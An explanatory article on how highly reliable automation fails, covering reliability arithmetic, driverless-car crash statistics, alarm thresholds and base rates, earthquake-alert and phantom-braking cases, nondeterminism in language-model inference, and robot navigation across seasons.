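# How highly reliable automation fails: noise, changing conditions, erratic partners, malfunctions and an unpredictable future

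## Reliability, failure and trust: what the words mean

Automation is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do. Examples include smoke alarms, autopilots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of how people come to depend on such machines, defines it more formally as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Good automation works almost every time, but it can still fail because a sensor misreads by chance, fog comes down, another driver does something strange, a part breaks, or events the machine has to predict take a less likely turn. People who design or supervise automation need to tell these causes apart, because replacing a broken sensor won't solve the problems caused by fog.

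An operator is a person who supervises the automation, uses it, or must take over from it, such as a pilot with the autopilot engaged or a nurse at a bedside monitor. A failure is any occasion when the automation does not do what its users need, whether or not a part is broken. For example, a driverless car that stops in a junction because it cannot interpret a police officer's hand signal has failed the people inside it and those stuck behind it, even if it is working exactly as its makers specified.

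Warning systems can fail in two ways. They can give a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no danger, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. They can also fail to warn of a real danger, which is called a miss. The two need to be counted separately because a detector that never sounds gives no false alarms but misses every danger.

### Reliability per what?

Reliability is the probability that automation does its task correctly over a stated unit of use and under stated conditions. The figure means little without the unit. Suppose an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, and failures at different steps are independent. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. The same agent is therefore 99.9% reliable per step and about 37% reliable per thousand-step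 task.

Driving is a more extreme case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how reliable American drivers are per mile. Road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a mile of human driving was 99.9999989% reliable if only deaths count as failures. That percentage does not show that the roads were safe, since crashes still killed 32,719 people that year.

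The conditions behind a reliability figure matter as much as its unit. Engineers build and test automation for a particular set of conditions, its design range. For vehicles this is usually called the operational design domain, and it may include only certain cities, road types or weather. A figure measured on dry streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how reliable the same car would be in snow.

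### What a clean record can prove

Highly reliable automation often has no recorded failures, but such a record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Under the statistical rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the formula to the statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to use it, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death has shown only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

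The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if the true chance of failure is p. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for n above 30.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet kills people no more often than human drivers do, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. If the rate were about the same as for human drivers, the fleet would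 have to drive some 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure never changes, so it covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. Three hundred failure-free runs in daylight don't limit the failure rate at night, and a record from before a software update comes from a slightly different car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) accepted that these assumptions are normally wrong for cars but thought the calculation was still worth doing because it gives the best case. If a record is too short to support a claim even when nothing changes, the claim is overoptimistic.

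Strigini also objected that nobody judges a car by its miles alone. Engineers have reasons to expect it to be safe before it goes on the road, and the driving matters only for how much it adds to that expectation, which is sometimes very little. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had argued in 1993 that flying an airliner before certification added almost nothing to the case that its chance of an accident was one in a billion per hour.

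### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Within their design range, the cars do all the driving. By Waymo's own count, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

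Here too, the difference is hard to see in a percentage of miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, so 99.99993% of Waymo's miles and 99.9996% of human miles passed without an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, those rates come to roughly 180 crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for the human benchmark.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already analysed the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The biggest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among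 human drivers.

Researchers outside the company arrived at a smaller number. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes and picked out those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco.

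How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers depends on the benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. The IIHS study uses unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars do better than either benchmark, but the fivefold difference between the benchmarks is a good reason to distrust any single percentage.

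A crash count is an odd measure of failure. It includes crashes that the automation could hardly have prevented. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 28 happened when the Waymo car was already standing still, and the researchers judged the car to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in only 10. The count also misses every failure that ends without a collision, such as a taxi stranding its passengers or blocking a fire engine.

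Waymo's comparison has other gaps. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car allegedly contributed, and it excludes freeways, where the company has few miles. None of the five cities gets much snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo does not yet test deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The cars can also request information from a remote human assistant when their software cannot interpret a situation, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and the remote staff.

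About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody aboard, which left fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) compared driverless and human-driven vehicles by the share of their more severe crashes that injured anyone. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They do not account for all of Waymo's advantage, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

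Teoh and colleagues caution that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo has had a series of recent recalls despite its good crash record, as the trade outlet CBT News noted in its story on the IIHS study.

### Trust and reliance

Reliable automation does people little good if they ignore it, and it can do harm if they rely on it where they shouldn't. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the automation's advice or leaving it in control. People are more likely to rely on automation they trust, but trust alone doesn't determine whether they do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch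 it on, or doubt it but be too busy to do the job by hand.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants identified colours with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust in it did not differ. A single null result is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring people's trust from their behaviour.

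Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, or overreliance, and too little leads to disuse, or rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each: pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not step in as it crashed the aircraft, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, so people's own reports are not enough.

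An operator's trust can match the automation's capability on average and still be wrong most of the time, so Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. For example, if a lane-keeping system is nearly perfect in sunshine and poor in heavy rain, a driver who trusts it moderately in all weather is about right on average, but too wary in sunshine and too relaxed in heavy rain.

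To do better, that driver needs information, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). When automation is very reliable, an operator learns little from its performance. Someone who has used a system 1,000 times without a failure can use the rule of three to put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but still doesn't know which conditions would cause a failure. To learn that, they have to understand how the automation works and what makes it fail.

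### Five causes and one question

A working classification has five causes of failure: noise, changing operating conditions, erratic partners, malfunctions and the unpredictability of the future. We can tell them apart by asking what single change would have prevented a given failure, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist.

- If a fresh reading from the same healthy sensors would probably have picked the cyclist out, the cause was noise, meaning random variation in sensing or processing while every part works as specified.
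- If the car would have stopped in the clear weather for which its makers built and tested it, but fog had come down, the cause was a change in operating conditions.
- If the car would have stopped had the cyclist not ridden through a red light, the cause was an erratic partner, a person or machine whose actions the automation depends on and who departs from the behaviour it assumes.
- If replacing a cracked camera or correcting a line of code would have saved the cyclist, the cause was a malfunction, a departure of the automation from its own specification.
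- If only knowledge that nobody could yet have had would have helped, because nothing measurable had settled which way the cyclist would swerve, the cause was the unpredictability of the future.

Sometimes more than one change would have prevented a failure. If a car crashes because its worn sensor works in sunshine but fails in rain, either a new sensor or dry weather would have prevented the crash.

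## Noise in sensing and processing

Repeated weighings of the same 20-gram mass on a good balance will differ slightly, even though neither the mass nor the balance has changed. In its article on signal detection theory, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a balance whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. About one reading in twenty will then be off by more than 0.4 grams, and nobody can predict which one.

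An automated system is noisy when it gives different outputs in identical situations, even though no part has broken and conditions haven't changed. Engineers can often measure the error rate accurately by repeating a test many times, but they can't predict the error in a single run.

Some unwanted warnings have causes other than noise. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "false alarm" only for a random activation that corresponds to no threat and makes no sense to the driver. They use "unnecessary alarm" for a warning about a situation that the algorithm rates as hazardous but the driver does not, such as a car ahead slowing to turn off the road. A less noisy sensor would reduce false alarms but would not stop unnecessary alarms, because those occur when the algorithm is working as its designers intended.

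### How noise produces misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory explains how noise turns into wrong decisions. It began in the 1950s as a theory of electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later took it up. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. On the paper's made-up scale, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading of 25 could come from either.

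The test needs a threshold, a reading at or above which the diagnosis is "disease". Swets and colleagues set it at 30. Diseased eyes with readings below 30 are misses, and healthy eyes with readings of 30 or more are false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch more of the diseased eyes but also cause more false alarms. As long as the readings for healthy and diseased eyes overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

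How far the two sets of readings overlap depends on the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the average reading with the danger present and the average reading without it, in standard deviations. If both sets of readings follow normal curves of equal width, anyone can work it out from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions that do. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A second measure, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. It equals −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a negative value means the alarm sounds readily.

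An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the two measures should be kept separate. It concerns people recognising faces, but the arithmetic is the same for machines. Suppose one detector has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has 98% and 50%. If danger is present on half of the occasions, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, even though both have a d′ of 2. They differ only in their thresholds, so adjusting that one setting would make them identical.

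Swets and colleagues give similar figures for breast cancer screening. If radiologists recall every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recall 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would find 95 cancers but would also recall 50 healthy women. Finding more cancers without more false alarms requires better evidence, such as a sharper image or a second test.

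### When the danger is rare

A false-alarm rate says how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. An operator who hears an alarm needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is true. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, call this the positive predictive value. By Bayes' theorem it depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p, which is the proportion of checks on which the danger is really there:

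P(danger given alarm) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the event it watches for is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. In a million checks, the event is present 100 times, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds on 1% of the other 999,900 checks, which makes 9,999 false alarms. About 1% of its 10,098 alarms are therefore true.

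This detector is very good, with a d′ of about 4.7 and the right answer on 99% of checks. Its alarms are mostly false because it has far more chances to give a false alarm than a true one. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly be wrong when it sounds.

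Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the designers raise it until the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the hit rate falls to about 82%. A million checks then produce about 100 false alarms, but 18 misses instead of 1, and more than half of the alarms are still false.

Laboratory studies of alarms rarely reproduce this problem, because waiting for rare events would take too long. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid for spotting threats in photographs. Over 100 trials, it produced 21 hits, 11 misses and 9 false alarms, so 70% of its alarms were true. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1 trial in 10,000 contained a threat, about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be true.

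### Why designers still choose low thresholds

Designers could make alarms more believable by setting high thresholds. But *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports that they generally choose low ones, which give many more false alerts than misses. They do so because they assume a miss does more harm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false.

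The assumption leads to a simple rule for when to sound an alarm. Let M be the harm from a miss, A the harm from a false alarm, and q the probability of danger given the evidence. Silence has an expected harm of qM and an alarm has an expected harm of (1 − q)A, so the alarm should sound whenever q is greater than A/(A + M). If a missed collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless warning, the system should warn whenever the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the detector with 101 false alarms for every true one is worth having if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm.

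Wickens and Colcombe tested two alert thresholds on student pilots, who kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. With a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave false alarms for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe judged the extra false alarms worthwhile, even though pilots complied less with the alerts. But more than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course, so most alerts were true under both thresholds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pilots would tolerate an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100.

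The rule also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed. But if operators begin to ignore the alarm, each false alarm also makes true ones less useful, so the best threshold is higher than the one the formula gives.

### What more readings buy

More evidence can reduce misses and false alarms together, and the simplest way to get it is to measure again. If n readings have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the variance of their sum is nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. For the balance in the encyclopedia's example, the standard deviation is 0.1 grams for the average of four weighings and 0.02 grams for the average of a hundred.

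Averaging increases a detector's sensitivity by the same factor, √n. A detector with a d′ of 2 and its threshold at the midpoint makes each kind of error 16% of the time. If it averages four independent readings, its d′ is 4 and the error rates fall to about 2.3%. With sixteen readings they fall to about 1 in 30,000.

A detector can also require several checks to agree before it sounds an alarm. Here is how that would affect the rare-event detector's results over a million occasions with 100 real events, if the errors in repeated checks were independent.

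| Rule for sounding the alarm | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One positive check, higher threshold | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |
| Two positive checks out of two | 98 | 2 | 100 | 49% |
| Three positive checks out of three | 97 | 3 | 1 | 99% |

With two more checks, an alarm that was almost always wrong becomes almost always right, and the checks add only two misses per million occasions.

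Averaging readings also takes time. If a car's sensor gives ten readings a second, averaging four to halve the error takes 0.4 seconds, in which a car doing 67 miles an hour travels 12 metres. Halving the error again takes sixteen readings and 48 metres. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, describes a fundamental trade-off in which an earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. Wickens and Colcombe likewise note that the information behind an alert becomes more reliable the longer the alert is delayed. Some of that gain is unrelated to noise, because by then two aircraft have less time left to change course.

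Many systems use a filter, a running average that gives older readings less and less weight. A simple one multiplies its previous estimate by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the newest reading. This cuts the standard deviation to about 23% of a single reading's, as much as averaging 19 readings would. But the filter also smooths out the first signs of a real emergency. If the true value suddenly jumps, the estimate takes seven readings to get halfway to the new value.

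All these gains depend on independent errors. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρσ² however many readings there are. With a correlation of just 0.25, the average of a million readings still has more than half the standard deviation of one reading.

On December 4, 2025, the United States Geological Survey's (USGS) ShakeAlert system, which warns people of earthquakes seconds before the shaking arrives, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones received the alert through the federal emergency system and the MyShake app. Data from five seismometers had seemed to agree. But according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the five false readings came from one communications problem between Reno and the processing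 centres, the fourth came from a faulty seismometer, and the fifth came from a seismometer in a town that had picked up local noise.

Only the fifth reading was noise in the strict sense, and the other four were malfunctions. USGS says that such noise triggers are common but rarely large enough to matter. Five stations should have protected well against chance errors, but three of them shared a fault, so there were only three separate sources of error. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told the public broadcaster KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert. USGS is now improving the safeguards, but it can't simply wait for more data, because the system has to give its warning before the shaking arrives.

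### Phantom braking

Drivers of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y began complaining in 2021 that their cars braked for no apparent reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), drivers said the braking came without warning, "at random", and often several times in one drive.

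NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation that lasted more than four years. It covers 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, or nearly 4 for every 100 cars. Typically, a car travelling at motorway speed with nothing in the lane ahead lost 10 to 20 miles an hour in one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. NHTSA found no crashes. It closed the case in June 2026 and required no action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

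To the driver, this looks like noise because a healthy car on an ordinary road brakes for no visible reason. However, many drivers reported the errors on sunny roads with shadows across the surface, which suggests that certain conditions made an error more likely. Repeated braking in one drive also suggests that the errors were correlated. If they were, a few more camera images of the same shadow would not have helped much.

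A car that checks its cameras against radar should brake less often for shadows, because a shadow that confuses a camera does not affect radar. NHTSA found that Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch, in mid-2021, from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, but it did not say that the missing radar caused the problem.

Tesla released software updates aimed at phantom braking in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of noise because they rose with recalls and news coverage, and they cover phantom braking but not missed obstacles. If Tesla had raised the threshold for braking, phantom braking would have become rarer and missed obstacles more common, so the count would have fallen even if sensing had not improved.

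False braking can cause harm. In a separate investigation of Honda's emergency braking, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about Accords and CR-Vs, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them the system was working normally. Noise could explain both responses, because a random error seldom recurs on request and no part is broken. Braking that happened only in conditions the dealers did not recreate could also explain them.

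### Why a language model gives different answers

Noise can also arise inside a computer, without a sensor. A language model asked the same question twice often gives two different answers, mostly by design. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them.

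A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

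In practice it often doesn't. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps even fewer digits.

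Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the change in order between runs to graphics chips, which do many additions in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time. Horace He disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, he got exactly the same result every time. The operations that a language model uses to produce an answer do not normally depend on which parallel task finishes first.

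In He's account, the main cause is variation in how many requests a server processes together. To save time, the server handles requests from many users in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so someone who asks the same question at a busy moment and at a quiet one may get slightly different scores. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

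*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output, because the same token still scores highest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "have" ranked above "know" in one run, by 46.65% to 46.64%, and below it in another. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single swap can change the rest of the answer.

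Horace He tested how often this happens by asking an open model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When he replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

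The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with He's best version, which he had not fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this approach. Servers without such a fix still have the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) reports that the same prompt can still produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch.

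Small differences can add up to different test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic eliminated both kinds of variation on that test. The 9 points amount to only about three problems, because the competition has just 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

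For users, this variation is as unpredictable as a random draw, because the server's answers depend on the whole batch of requests and users can't see one another's. Given exactly the same batch, though, the server would return exactly the same answers, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* calls the cause numerical rather than stochastic. Much sensor noise is similarly unpredictable because nobody measures its causes.

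### Consistent and wrong

Removing the noise makes automation repeatable, which is useful to engineers because they can reproduce a failure and study it. It does not make the automation correct. If a balance reads 1 gram too high, the average of a thousand weighings will be a very precise wrong answer. Statisticians call a constant error of this kind bias, and split the average squared error into two parts:

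mean squared error = bias² + variance

Averaging readings reduces the variance but not the bias. A balance with a bias of 1 gram and a standard deviation of 0.2 grams has a mean squared error of 1.04 square grams, and removing all the noise would only lower it to 1.

Language models have the same problem. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time when its software draws tokens at random. The majority answer from 101 runs would be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time on another question, the majority answer would be wrong about 98% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so if the answer is a single token, it will get the first question right every time and the second wrong every time. It would score perfectly on both questions in a test of consistency between runs.

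## Changing operating conditions

Averaging repeated readings does not correct a balance that always reads too high. But if the balance reads too high only in the cold, a thermometer helps, because it shows when to correct the reading or move the balance somewhere warmer.

When changed operating conditions cause a failure, the automation is working as built, but the situation is outside its design range or in a part of that range that its makers covered poorly. Unlike a chance misreading, which may disappear on the next attempt, a failure caused by fog will probably recur until the fog lifts and affect identical vehicles on the same road.

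### The design range

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving without human help, but only in particular areas or conditions, known here as its design range. If something goes wrong, it must stop safely on its own. With no driver to notice worsening weather, the car or its remote staff must also recognise when it is leaving that range.

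An automated system's stated operating range can include conditions its makers have not tested well. For a self-driving car, "freeways in Phoenix" covers a dry Tuesday afternoon and also the same road at two in the morning with half its lanes coned off. A company may have millions of miles of experience in the afternoon conditions but very little with the lane closures at night. Some automation has no written range. The conditions a language model can handle depend largely on its training text, which most users cannot inspect.

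Makers can also change a machine's operating conditions by sending it somewhere new. In November 2025, Waymo began offering the public freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025). Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described freeway driving without a human backup as "very easy to learn, but very hard to master", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Most freeway miles are simpler than city miles because they have no crossings and few pedestrians, so much of the difficulty lies in rare situations.

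### What an average hides

Suppose a machine succeeds 99.9% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up 99% of its use, and 80% of the time in the rest. If w is the share of use in rare conditions, its overall failure rate is

(1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.2

With w at 1%, that comes to 0.299%, so the machine is 99.7% reliable on average, but two thirds of its failures occur in 1% of its use.

| Share of use in rare conditions | Average reliability | Share of failures that occur in rare conditions |
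|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.88% | 17% |
| 1% | 99.70% | 67% |
| 5% | 98.9% | 91% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 96% |

The machine is the same in every row. If its owner moves it to a snowier city and the rare conditions grow from 1% to 10% of its use, it will fail seven times as often.

Typical use is a poor test of how the machine handles rare conditions. In 300 typical runs, the machine meets them about three times, and there is a 55% chance that it never fails in them. By the rule of three, engineers need 300 runs without a failure in the rare conditions to show that the failure rate there is below about 1%. Collecting that many would take about 30,000 typical runs. Creating the conditions on a test track or in simulation is much quicker, but engineers can only create conditions they have thought of.

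An operator should be on guard after even one failure. By the same arithmetic, there is a 67% chance that a machine that has just failed is in the rare conditions, where it fails one time in five. If conditions stay the same and attempts within them are independent, its next attempt has about a 13% chance of failing, which is 45 times the average. If noise had caused the failure instead, the risk would be 0.3% on every attempt, including the next one.

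### A year in a subarctic forest

Researchers usually test navigation software for robots on city streets or in other places with little seasonal change. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) tested nine such methods over twelve months in a Quebec forest, where temperatures vary by 60 °C and up to six metres of snow falls each year.

The team drove a half-tonne robot repeatedly along six routes, from a 300-metre paved loop to a 2.2-kilometre run along forest roads and through a quarry. The robot carried cameras, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The team recorded data over 64 kilometres and afterwards used each method to estimate where the robot had been. A person steered on most runs, so the team measured errors in estimated position, not crashes.

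Boxan and colleagues distinguish disturbances, which are short events such as a collision, from stressors, which are long-lasting conditions such as months of deep snow. A robot may be able to coast through a patch of ice, but a whole winter requires different equipment, so the team used tracks instead of wheels from January to March. Some causes can be either, such as rain, which may last ten minutes or a week.

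The study also classifies systems by how their performance changes under stress. A sensitive system's error grows steadily, which gives its operator some warning. A brittle system, which the study considers the riskiest kind to deploy, fails without warning. A robust system largely keeps its performance, and a resilient one recovers after losing it. The study offers these as loose descriptions because several stresses usually act at once in the field and are hard to separate.

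The simplest method did surprisingly well, drifting by an average of 3.6% of the distance travelled. It used only a count of wheel turns and motion sensors that tracked the robot's direction. Methods that also used cameras, lidar or radar were about 10 percentage points worse on average before any correction from recognising revisited places, although all the lidar methods beat the simplest one. The best camera method drifted by 8.7%, whereas its developers had reported 0.29% on a standard benchmark. This thirtyfold difference is only a rough guide, because the cameras and the error measure also differed.

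DROID-SLAM, one of the camera methods, uses a neural network that its developers trained on computer-generated scenes. In the forest it drifted by more than 13% on average and did worse than the wheel-counting method on all six routes. It also stopped partway through 5.1% of runs, which the researchers attribute to a recording made at night.

To isolate the effect of the seasons, the team compared 20 kilometres of summer, autumn and winter data from two routes, this time measuring errors in distance travelled. DROID-SLAM and one other camera method became significantly worse after the summer. The wheel-counting method's median error doubled, from just under 0.9% to 1.8%. One lidar method stayed below 0.6% in all three seasons, probably because its scans included the treetops, which keep their shape when snow covers the ground. Winter therefore affected some camera methods much more than that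 lidar method, even though the robot and the forest were the same.

A radar method failed more abruptly, breaking off in 17% of runs, mostly at one creek crossing. As the robot tipped downhill, the radar picked up the ground on one side and empty sky on the other, which left too few points to match with earlier scans. Noise would have scattered the failures along the routes. The only complete failure of a lidar method came from an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space a program has reserved for it. This was a malfunction that a change of season would not have fixed.

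Some of the trouble came more from the unfamiliar forest than from the seasons. Many methods try to recognise places the robot has visited before, and they did this badly all year because one stretch of boreal forest looks much like another.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. On faster roads, the software could slow for a flood when it needed to stop.

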